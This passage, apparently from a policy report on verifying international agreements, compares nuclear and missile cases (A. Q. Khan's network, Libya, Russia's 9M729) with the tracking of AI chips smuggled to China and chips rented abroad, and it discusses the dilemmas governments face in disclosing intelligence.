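Tracking nuclear suppliers revealed much less about Libya's other weapons. American analysts estimated that Libya had made up to about 100 tons of mustard agent, but it declared about 24. It also hid several hundred munitions filled with the agent that became known only after Qadhafi fell in 2011.

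### The argument over waiting

Albright and Hinderstein (2005), in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, write that Western agencies suspected Pakistani help for Iran's centrifuges by the early 1990s, but that little was done to stop it. The BBC China reached Taranto more than a decade later, and the agencies had understood the network well for only the last few years of that time.

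| Date | What American or British intelligence had learned |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Pakistan was probably helping Iran's centrifuge program |
| April 2000 | Khan was linked to equipment going to a Middle Eastern customer, thought to be Libya |
| September 2000 | The network was preparing to mass-produce centrifuge parts |
| March 2002 | Khan was running the network through associates in Dubai and had a factory in Malaysia |
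| July 2002 | The network was central to every part of Libya's nuclear weapons program |
| January 2003 | Libya might be making worrying progress with the network's help |

Tenet defended the wait by arguing that acting too early would remove only part of the network and let the rest grow back. A seizure in 2000 might have stopped one delivery without revealing the banks, shipping companies and individuals that the intelligence services identified later. It would also have warned Khan to change his methods.

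The argument against waiting is that the network kept selling in the meantime. In *Fallout*, Collins and Frantz call the eventual action too little, too late. Tobey accepts that Iran clearly benefited from trade with the network, but thinks the services used their intelligence well in Libya's case.

Waiting to act against Libya turned out to do little harm because Libya could not make the equipment work, but the intelligence services did not know this at the time. From 2001 the American agencies believed that Libya could have a bomb within six years, so by their own estimate they took a considerable risk when they spent almost two of those years watching.

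Any assessment of this decision depends partly on when the CIA recruited Urs Tinner. If it recruited him in 2000, it had a source in the network during three years of sales and could perhaps have acted sooner. If the Tinner family began helping only in June 2003, the CIA acted within four months.

Sabotage may also have made it safer for the CIA to wait, because it could delay the customers while the agency kept watching. According to the New York Times account in Dawn, the Tinners helped the agency sabotage equipment bound for Libya and Iran, years before the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges. But sabotage also makes a customer's failures harder to interpret, since Libya's engineers may have struggled partly because someone had tampered with their machines.

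Seizure and sabotage do not work well against designs. According to Dawn, a diplomat said in 2008 that the IAEA had known since 2005 of an advanced nuclear weapon design that the network was offering in electronic form. The United States could ship Libya's centrifuges out of the country, but it could not be sure of finding every copy of a computer file.

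## Tracking AI chips diverted to China

AI programs also depend on equipment that few companies can make. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Smugglers have used false paperwork and routed shipments through third countries, much as Khan's network did. American investigators have traced some of these shipments in detail, but their evidence shows far more about how the chips reached China than about what anyone trained on them.

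### The records a chip leaves

Contract factories called foundries make Nvidia's chips, and companies such as Super Micro Computer build them into servers, usually eight to a machine. The servers may then pass through several more owners. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that chips had reached China "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

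| Step | Useful records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Number of chips made of each design | The foundry and the chip designer |
| Chip designer | Sales, serial numbers, requests for technical support | Nvidia or a competitor |
| Server maker | Purchase orders, the buyer's stated location, inspection reports | The server maker |
| Distributor and shipper | Packing lists, customs declarations, delivery addresses | Freight companies and customs services in each country |
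| Shell company | Ownership, bank transfers | Company registries and banks |
| Data center | Equipment lists, electricity use | The operator and the power company |
| Cloud service | Customer accounts, payments, hours of use | The cloud provider |

The records get less reliable further down the table, because a foundry has little reason to lie about how many chips it made, while a shell company may exist only to misreport where they went.

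The United States can obtain many of these records without spying, because the chip designers and several server makers are American and have to answer subpoenas. To check an American program, China would have to steal Nvidia's customer list or persuade someone to hand it over. This kind of tracking would therefore help the United States much more than China in an agreement that bound both countries.

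### Earthmade Computer

On October 1, 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of sending servers worth more than $300 million to buyers in China, including the Chinese government, in 2023 and 2024. The charges are conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. No court has yet ruled on them.

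Lui and his partners allegedly told American manufacturers that the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where they could be exported without a license at the time. Freight companies then sent the servers on to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the evidence for one order of 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips, which Lui bought for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed that they went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterward, one of his alleged partners told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

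The packing list matched the cover story, so an investigator with only the shipping papers would have found nothing wrong. The email links the servers to China. Bank records support the larger charge. Prosecutors say two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million in 2024. Shipping companies normally receive money for moving goods, so payments that large from them are hard to explain as freight.

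The indictment came late for anyone trying to follow a training run. It dates from September 2026, at least 20 months after most of the alleged shipments, and DeepSeek needed only about two months to train V3. Investigators may have known about the shipments much earlier, but a criminal case takes time to build. An intelligence service could act on a single intercepted email the same day, though it might be unable to show the email to anyone.

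### Counting servers that do not work

The largest known case concerns Super Micro. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the company, including its co-founder Wally Liaw. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* describes the case as involving the diversion of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Liaw pleaded not guilty. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

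The case suggests that inspectors can be deceived. In August 2025, Super Micro's own compliance staff counted 2,107 servers at a buyer's site. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. The US Commerce Department visited that December. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the indictment describes a recording from the day before the visit, in which a Taiwanese broker named Willy Sun and his associates used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and switched them. During the visit, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. He pleaded guilty to four counts on November 12, 2026, and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask.

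A count of boxes and stickers is therefore weak evidence that chips are where they should be. Electricity use is a better check. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier for DeepSeek's cluster, 2,107 working servers with eight chips each would draw about 25 megawatts, while dummy servers would draw almost nothing. A buyer could still explain low electricity use by claiming that the servers were waiting for installation, so an inspector would want to switch some on and have them run a calculation.

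EconoTimes counts five American prosecutions with 14 defendants. In a Florida case, the supposed buyer of the chips was a real estate company that had never completed a property deal. In a Texas case, a warehouse allegedly removed Nvidia's markings and relabeled the goods with an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Taiwanese prosecutors have separately charged nine people and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips entered China.

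These cases have produced guilty pleas and judgments, but in one the court excluded key evidence. Intelligence analysts can use evidence that a court would exclude, and their conclusions do not need to meet the standard of a criminal trial. This lets them reach conclusions faster, but it also makes those conclusions easier for the accused to dismiss.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia's objections

Nvidia long maintained that there was no evidence of smuggling. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, pointed out that one of its most advanced systems weighs nearly 1.8 metric tons and will not fit in a pocket or backpack. But the alleged smugglers used freight companies, which can carry equipment that heavy.

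In November 2025 Huang said in an interview that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. By then its general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, because some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments had been blocked. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* dates that decision to June 2025 and notes that Huang could not recall when he had learned of it. Nvidia's failure to find diversion is weak evidence that none occurred if customers control what its inspectors can see.

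Huang changed his position in December 2026, telling senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written statement to the same hearing, he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He argued that no company could stop smuggling alone.

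The accusation against Megaspeed remains unproven. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof and was still investigating, and the Justice Department has its own inquiry. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist in November 2026, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. The listing shows that officials take the suspicion seriously, but the government can blacklist a company without proving a case in court.

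Nvidia probably has better records of its customers than any intelligence service, but it loses revenue whenever it finds a problem with one. Its judgment has also been questioned. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee as saying that Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip maker. The company has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence.

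### How much training the chips could support

The 27 servers in the Earthmade case cost about $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million buys about 1,070 servers, or roughly 8,500 chips if each server holds eight. The true number would be only about 5,700 if the $300 million is what the buyers in China paid and they paid 50% more than the American price. The shipments also included the older and slower A100.

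The formula used earlier for DeepSeek turns the higher number into training compute. Suppose all 8,500 chips were H100s and ran together for 90 days at the 34% utilization that DeepSeek achieved on V3:

8,500 × 10^15 × 0.34 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about seven times the compute of V3. But it is an upper bound on what these chips could do in 90 days, and the real figure is probably far lower:

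- The shipments took place over two years, so the chips did not all arrive in time for the same run.
- Different buyers may have ended up with them. Ten equal buyers would have 850 chips each, enough for about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.
- Some may have sat in storage for lack of power, cooling or networking equipment, or because a dealer was waiting for a better price.
- A company with customers needs many of its chips to answer their requests, which leaves fewer for training.

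Even a tenth of the chips could perform more than 10^24 FLOP, the limit Scher and colleagues propose, in about six weeks. Scattering the chips would therefore rule out the largest training runs but not every prohibited one.

The result is also not an upper bound on all smuggling, because it covers only one case. Estimating the total requires guessing what share of smuggled chips investigators detect. If they detected half, the 8,500 chips would imply a total of 17,000, and if they detected a tenth, 85,000. Nobody outside the trade knows the share, and it probably differs between careless and careful smugglers. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that smuggling had probably helped Chinese developers stay close behind American ones, along with more efficient models, computing abroad and distillation, but did not say how much each had contributed.

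### What a shipment proves under the current rules

A chip shipment is evidence of a violation only if the rules prohibit it, and the American rules changed twice in 2026. The first change loosened them. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would refuse to license certain chips for China, and officials now decide case by case. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of the amount sold for use in the United States. The chips that President Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell to China include the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory.

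The second change, in force since November 19, mostly tightened export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a license, with an exception for preapproved companies. The November rule also covers foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

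| Event | What it meant in 2024 | What it means in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A company in China receives H200 chips | Probably a violation | Possibly a licensed sale |
| A Singaporean company imports H100 servers for its own use | Legal without a license | A violation without a license |
| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys H100 servers | A violation without a license | The same |
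| A Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia | Widely treated as legal | The data center needs a license |

The new rule should make smuggling through Southeast Asia easier to spot, because exporters now have to justify shipments to the region. But the licensed sales make smuggled chips harder to identify inside China, because an intelligence service that learns of Nvidia chips in a Chinese data center can no longer assume they are illegal. It would need to compare each chip's model and serial number with the license, and stickers can easily be removed, as Sun's associates allegedly showed.

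Licensed sales also far exceed the known smuggling. Head Topics reports that from December 2025 to May 2026, the US government approved the shipment of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. Some of these may never have arrived, but the estimated 8,500 chips in the Earthmade case are less than 1% of that number. For verification, knowing how the licensed chips are used matters much more than tracking the smuggled ones. Licensed sales come with records of the buyer and the quantity, so allowing them gives the United States a better view of China's computing power but also adds to it.

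These rules do not bind the Chinese government, which has not promised to refrain from buying American chips. Proof of smuggling shows that an exporter broke American law, but it would show a Chinese violation only if an agreement required China to declare its chips or limit what it trained on them.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use AI chips without owning them or bringing them into China, so the shipping papers for those chips can be entirely truthful. After the United States tightened its export controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's biggest importers of advanced AI chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to data centers that rented computing time to Chinese companies.

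The legal position was unclear until November. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security once advised that providing computing power fell outside the export rules because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The bureau now says its rules have prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies since 2023. Anyone accusing a company over a rental from 2024 will have to address both statements.

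The November rule applies when a data center, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Computing power provided to companies from other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran, also counts toward the threshold, but the rule exempts systems that choose what online stores and social media show their users. Data centers already over the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license.

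At V3's utilization, 750 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 45 days, or about 16 days with the faster arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume. A company could therefore stay below the American threshold and still break the limit they propose. It could apparently also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers, though a single training run would be hard to divide among them.

Rentals do have one advantage for an investigator, because a cloud bill shows how long the chips were used as well as how many there were. A purchase record shows only the number, leaving time as the other large unknown in the formula. An invoice for 2,048 chips running continuously for eight weeks would be good evidence of a training run like V3's.

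Detecting Chinese companies that rent chips abroad depends heavily on whether the data center knows who its customers are. Under the new rule, exporters are expected to keep records of how a data center checks its customers and their owners. If the data center does not supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These checks might catch a Chinese company that rents in its own name or through an obvious subsidiary, but they are less likely to catch one that pays a local company to rent for it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those disclosures would help to find missing chips but not to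 identify who is using the others.

### Chips made in China

An order for 1,500 AI chips is not suspicious in the way the order for 1,500 valves was in the Khan case. Chip makers lawfully sell millions of AI chips, and the same chip can train a dangerous model or run a harmless chatbot.

China also makes its own AI chips. Chan cites industry figures that Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, and that Huawei accounted for about half of those sales. Huawei was expected to produce 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000. Both companies' chips are slower than Nvidia's best, but Huawei partly compensates by connecting hundreds of its chips into one system. When Huawei makes a chip in China and sells it to a Chinese data center, the chip doesn't go through foreign customs and the payment probably doesn't go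 through a foreign bank.

Foreign companies further up the supply chain hold some records. Chinese foundries still rely on imported machines to print circuits onto silicon wafers, and the companies that make the machines know how many they have sold. Chan cites a report that the foundries aim to raise advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. But the number of working chips also depends on the yield, the share of chips on each wafer that have no serious defects. If a wafer had room for 60 large chips, 20,000 wafers would give 240,000 working chips at a yield of 20% and 720,000 at a yield of 60%. Foundries guard their yields closely, so a foreign service would probably need a source inside one to narrow that range.

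Even these records may disappear. Chinese companies are developing their own chipmaking machines, and Chan argues that American export controls have accelerated the effort. If he is right, the controls limit China's computing power for now but make it harder to measure later.

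## Russia's 9M729 missile and accusing without showing the evidence

In the chip smuggling cases, American prosecutors can show a court emails and bank records. But when the United States accused Russia of building a prohibited missile, the 9M729, it was unwilling to show its evidence. Over more than five years, it gave some details to Russia, some to its allies and very few to the public.

### What the treaty banned

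The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, along with their launchers. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal. Inspectors visited missile sites until May 2001, and after that each side had to rely on its own intelligence.

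The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains two of the treaty's rules that later mattered a great deal. The treaty defined the range of a cruise missile, which flies like a small unmanned jet, as the distance it could cover before running out of fuel, however short its test flights were. It also allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from land, at any range, if it used a fixed launcher that served only for tests.

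The United States said Russia had tested, produced and eventually deployed a ground-launched cruise missile with a range well inside the banned band.

### Why neither kind of test proved a violation

Dan Coats, who oversaw the American intelligence agencies, gave the fullest public account of the alleged violation in November 2018, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. He said Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to distances below 500 km.

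Each kind of test had an innocent explanation. A long flight from a fixed launcher could be a test of a naval missile, and a short flight from a truck could be a test of a short-range army missile. But if Russia used the same missile for both, that missile could be launched from a truck and fly a banned distance. The American case therefore depended on showing that both kinds of test used the same missile.

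Identifying the violation was difficult because Russia was also developing legal cruise missiles and testing them at the same site. Coats said the 9M729 closely resembled other missiles from the same design bureau, Novator. The United States knew in 2008 that Russia was testing a new cruise missile. But Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress in 2015 that the government did not learn until later in the tests that the missile was ground-launched.

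The American government has never said publicly how it matched the missiles. Satellite photographs could show the launchers, and radar could show how far a missile flew. To establish that the missiles were identical, the government probably also needed evidence such as telemetry, intercepted messages or reports from a source inside the program. Any of these would have been worth protecting, which may be why Coats gave reporters the conclusion without the evidence.

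An AI agreement could run into the same problem. Suppose it limited the total computation used to train any model to 10^24 FLOP, and a developer did two training runs of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in different data centers. Both runs would be legal if they produced separate models. But if engineers started one run with the weights from the other, training the final model would have taken 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the limit. A foreign intelligence service might be able to prove this with a log showing that the engineers had copied the weights across, but publishing the log would reveal to the developer that someone had been in its network.

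### What Washington told Russia, its allies and the public

The disclosures below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service and a 2018 U.S. State Department fact sheet, *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

| Date | What the United States disclosed | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 | Concern about the tests | Congress |
| May 2013 | The same concern | Russia, in private |
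| January 2014 | A possible violation | NATO allies, and then the public after a press report |
| July 2014 | A formal finding that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile, without the missile's name | The public, and President Vladimir Putin in a letter from President Barack Obama |
| By 2017 | Coordinates of the tests, the companies involved and the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis | Russia |
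| November 2017 | The missile's Russian designation, 9M729 | The public |
| November 2018 | The pattern of tests, and the fielding of several battalions | The public, as Coats prepared to brief NATO officials |

Some members of Congress wanted to know why the government had taken so long. Two senators asked whether it had kept quiet to protect the New START treaty, which was before the Senate in 2010. The Congressional Research Service thinks the more likely reason is that a few test flights did not provide enough data for a confident finding. Gottemoeller's account supports this for the early years, but it does not explain why more than a year passed between the briefings to Congress and the first approach to Russia.

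The July 2014 finding added almost nothing to the treaty's wording. A senior official told the journal Arms Control Today that the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in it and that the tests took place at Kapustin Yar in western Russia. But the State Department did not say which missile it meant, how many tests there had been or when they occurred. Over the next few years, many outside experts guessed that it was the R-500, a shorter-range cruise missile, while others suggested the RS-26, a ballistic missile, or a naval missile fired from the wrong kind of launcher. The United States later said it meant neither the R-500 nor the RS-26.

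The United States gave Russia much more detail than it gave the public, even though Russia was the country most likely to use the information against American sources. Sharing the coordinates of a Russian test revealed only that the United States had noticed the test, which Moscow probably assumed anyway. Sharing the chassis designation was riskier because a satellite cannot photograph an internal name, so Russian investigators could infer that the Americans had a document, an intercept or an informant.

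Once Russia had these details, keeping them from the public did little to protect American sources from Russia. Discretion did leave Putin room to abandon the missile without admitting anything, and each published detail would have led to questions about others. Still, Washington could have published the coordinates and company names when it gave them to Russia, so that outside analysts could look for the test launchers in commercial satellite images.

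### Russia's denials and counter-accusations

For more than four years Russia denied that the missile existed. It also asked for more information, which Coats described as an attempt to find out how the United States had detected the violation. Coats may be right, but a government that had done nothing wrong would also have asked for evidence, so the requests prove little.

Russia changed its account after the United States published the missile's designation, acknowledging the 9M729 but saying that its range was legal. In November 2018, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov described it as an upgraded missile for the army's Iskander-M system. He said that Russia had fired it to its maximum range in September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 km. According to Coats, Russia still refused to answer questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher.

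Russia could have explained those flights as tests of a naval missile. A Russian article in October 2014 mentioned a 2,600 km cruise missile test the year before and quoted a Defense Ministry source as saying that the missile was a naval one, fired from land to save money. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that Russian officials offered this explanation in meetings with the Americans. If they had, the United States would have had to accept it or show how it knew that the naval missile and the army missile were the same.

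Russia also accused the United States of three violations:

- It said that the target missiles in American missile defense tests were themselves intermediate-range missiles. The United States replied that the treaty allowed old rocket stages for research and that the targets had never carried weapons.
- It said that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States replied that a drone returns to base and can fly again.
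- It said that the MK-41 launchers at an American missile defense site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, as the same type of launcher does on warships. The United States replied that the version on land lacked the necessary software and equipment.

American officials had already rejected the launcher charge at talks in September 2014, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S. Face Off Over INF Treaty*. This was probably the strongest of Russia's three charges. The Russians could see a launcher in Romania that looked like the naval one, but they could not see its software. The treaty did not require the two versions to look different, and the Congressional Research Service expected Russia to be hard to convince.

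### What persuaded the allies

NATO's position hardened in stages. In December 2017, a month after Defense Secretary Jim Mattis briefed his allied counterparts, the alliance declared that a Russian missile system "raises serious concerns", RFE/RL reported. In October 2018, NATO Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said the "most plausible assessment" was that Russia was in violation. On December 4, NATO's foreign ministers said the allies "have concluded" that the 9M729 violated the treaty.

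Stoltenberg said that briefings and shared intelligence had helped the allies to agree, according to NATO's transcript. The week before, Coats had announced a trip to Brussels to meet allied defense and intelligence officials. Allied governments may have seen evidence that the public has not. Russia had also damaged its own credibility by suddenly admitting that the missile existed.

But the final step from "most plausible" to "concluded" took only about two months, during which President Donald Trump announced that he would leave the treaty. Reuters' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018) describes something close to a bargain, in which allies led by Germany pressed Secretary of State Mike Pompeo to give diplomacy one last chance and in turn formally declared Russia in material breach. Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply.

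The allies' statement is weaker evidence of the violation than it looks, because governments that wanted to influence American policy had a reason to sign it. But they are unlikely to have signed something they disbelieved. In January, after meeting his Russian counterpart, German Foreign Minister Heiko Maas repeated that Germany believed the missile violated the treaty and that Russia should destroy it.

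### Why a display could not settle the missile's range

At talks in Geneva on January 15, 2019, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach a banned distance. In return, the United States would demonstrate that it could not convert the launchers in Romania to fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. Eight days later, Russia held a display anyway at a military park near Moscow, but American and NATO officials did not attend. TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers* describes a launcher that carried four missiles, while the older model carried two.

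The visitors saw launch canisters but no missile. According to The Diplomat (2019), the Russian Ministry of Defense said the 9M729 was 530 mm longer than the earlier 9M728 but had a range of 480 km, 10 km less than the older missile. It attributed the extra size to a heavier warhead and a better guidance system.

Length alone cannot confirm such a claim, because range depends on how much of that length holds fuel. Suppose a cruise missile half a meter wide burns 0.2 kg of fuel per kilometer. To fly 480 km, it would need about 96 kg, which would fill about 60 cm of its body. If the extra 53 cm held fuel too, it would add about 83 kg and more than 400 km of range. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a closed canister could hold either a legal missile or a banned one.

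A test flight would not have established the missile's maximum range either. A 480 km flight would have shown only that the missile could fly at least that far, because its crew could have loaded less fuel or ended the flight early. Andrea Thompson, who had succeeded Gottemoeller as the State Department's senior arms control official, said an inspection would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel".

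Her objection is convincing for the display Russia held, but less so for a thorough examination. Engineers who opened the missile, measured its fuel tank and tested its engine could have estimated its range fairly well. A large tank would have proved a violation without relying on secret intelligence, though a small one would have proved much less, since Russia could have shown a modified missile and hidden the unmodified ones. The United States may still have given up a useful opportunity by refusing to look.

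According to The War Zone, the general who gave the briefing also claimed that the only missiles Russia had fired to banned distances from Kapustin Yar during the period in question were intercontinental ones, which a different treaty covered. This contradicted Coats's account, and outsiders could not tell who was right without flight data. The two governments could have compared such data in the treaty's Special Verification Commission, which met in November 2016 and December 2017, but there is no public sign that they did.

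On February 2, 2019, the United States suspended its obligations and gave formal notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own participation the same day. The treaty ended on August 2.

### Debris in Ukraine

Better public evidence of the missile's range appeared six years later. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) quotes a senior Ukrainian official saying Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025. A military source said one of these missiles flew more than 1,200 km on October 5. Reuters examined images of debris from an attack that day on the village of Lapaiivka, over 600 km from Russian territory. Two fragments were marked 9M729, and Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile expert, found the parts consistent with what he expected of the missile. Dawn reported that the Kremlin's spokesman referred questions to the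 Defense Ministry.

If Russia fired the missile from its own territory, the debris alone shows that the version used in 2025 can fly farther than the claimed 480 km. The 1,200 km figure is less certain because it comes from an unnamed source in a country at war with Russia. Neither the debris nor that figure proves what the missile could do before 2019, since Russia was free to improve it after the treaty ended. The simplest explanation is that the missile had the longer range all along, as American intelligence had maintained.

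### Whether earlier disclosure would have changed Russian conduct

Gottemoeller argued in December 2015 that exposure was already restraining Russia. Moscow knew that others had discovered the program, she said, and could not pursue it freely without confirming the violation to the world. Russia had not deployed the missile at the time, but it apparently did so a year later. The accusation may have caused some delay, or Russia may have needed the time to manufacture missiles after it finished testing them in 2015.

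Russia also had strong reasons to continue. In 2007 its defense minister told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. By staying in and cheating, Russia could build the missile while the treaty still restrained the United States. Public accusations alone did not change these incentives, and the United States did not announce research on a comparable missile until December 2017.

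If the United States had published the missile's designation in 2014, Russia would probably have admitted three years sooner, before any deployment, that the missile existed. Publishing it might also have persuaded US allies earlier. But when Russia was forced to make that admission, it changed its story and kept the missile, and it would most likely have done the same in 2014.

An accusation might have worked better before Russia fired the missile from a mobile launcher. Until then, Russia could still have put the missile on ships and claimed that this had always been the plan. But the United States did not yet know that the missile was meant for use on land, and it probably learned this from the mobile launcher tests.

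## Intelligence shown to the public and to inspectors in Iraq, Syria and Iran

Governments that find a violation often keep it secret, as the United States at first did with Russia's 9M729 missile. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Carnegie and Carson say governments face a "disclosure dilemma" when exposing a violator would bring a political gain, such as support for sanctions, but would also let others adapt in ways that harm the government that exposed the violator.

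### Why a government may stay silent

The harm from disclosing intelligence is usually the loss of a source or a method. President John F. Kennedy won wide support in 1962 by publishing photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. But a CIA memo from the following March, quoted by Carnegie and Carson, warned that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". Disclosure can also prompt the other side to destroy evidence. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, Serb forces went back and scattered the remains.

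A government can publish its conclusion without the details, but Carnegie and Carson think this rarely works, because the accuser nearly always has a stake in the outcome. It can also show the raw intelligence only to trusted allies, but they are seldom the countries that need persuading. On the IAEA's 35-member board, for example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with an intercepted call but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

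States sometimes keep intelligence about a violation secret for reasons other than protecting their sources. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), argue that news of one violation can cause others. A country may want a bomb because its neighbor is building one, or may expect few consequences for breaking the rule because others already break it. In their formal model, one state enforces the rule, a second breaks it and a third watches. The enforcer does best to hide the violation if it can't reverse it and expects the third state to break the rule too.

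Suppose the enforcer counts one violator as a loss of 1 and two violators as a loss of 2.5. If it stays silent, it loses 1. If it discloses the violation, it loses nothing if pressure on the violator works, and 2.5 if the pressure fails and the third state breaks the rule too. Disclosure is then better only if the pressure has more than a 60% chance of working. That chance may be low for AI once a model exists, since nobody can confirm that its developer has deleted every copy. A government that discovered such a model might keep quiet so that other countries did not rush to train their own.

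Either motive could explain American behavior toward Pakistan. By November 1978 US officials knew that Pakistan was buying centrifuge technology, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb*. Carnegie and Carson write that officials withheld what they knew, even though they recognized that publicity would help them organize international pressure.

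### How an organization that keeps secrets can help

Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international organization that can keep secret what governments tell it. A government gives the details to a few of the organization's staff. The organization's experts check them against other evidence, and it publishes only its conclusions. Better still, the organization can use the tip to find its own evidence. For example, an inspector who finds uranium after a secret briefing can publish the laboratory results without revealing the briefing.

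They found that almost half of the international organizations they surveyed have some procedure for protecting sensitive information. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia is one of their main examples. The United States helped fund it but at first refused to hand over intelligence about senior leaders. After the tribunal adopted stronger protections, including more closed hearings, American intelligence helped prosecutors indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

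In the early 1990s, after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, the IAEA began to accept intelligence from members about each other, according to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of Carnegie and Carson's book. *Nuclear Proliferation*, the book's chapter on the agency (Carnegie and Carson, 2020), reports that better protection of intelligence led governments to share more of it and was followed by fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

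The increase in sharing is a natural result of the reform. The drop in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to the reform, because Carnegie and Carson say that the end of the Cold War made the reform possible. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear weapons efforts in the same years, largely for their own reasons.

An organization that depends on what governments choose to share will also detect some violations more easily than others. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country does, and the review notes that Iran has received more scrutiny than Pakistan, an American ally. That comparison is a little unfair to the agency, since Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the IAEA may inspect only some Pakistani sites.

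Secrecy is never complete either. An official at one organization told Carnegie and Carson that members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems, but that the arrangement is still useful because it keeps everyone else out. Keeping everyone else out would help little in an agreement on AI, because the United States and China would be the most likely to be accused and both are very good at breaking into networks.

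### Why inspectors need tips and tips need inspectors

Acton (2014) writes in *International Verification and Intelligence* that intelligence services are better than international inspectors at finding the first signs of a secret site. Inspectors can then go there and confirm or refute the suspicion, because other countries accept them as legitimate. He concludes that effective verification depends on services sharing what they know with inspectors.

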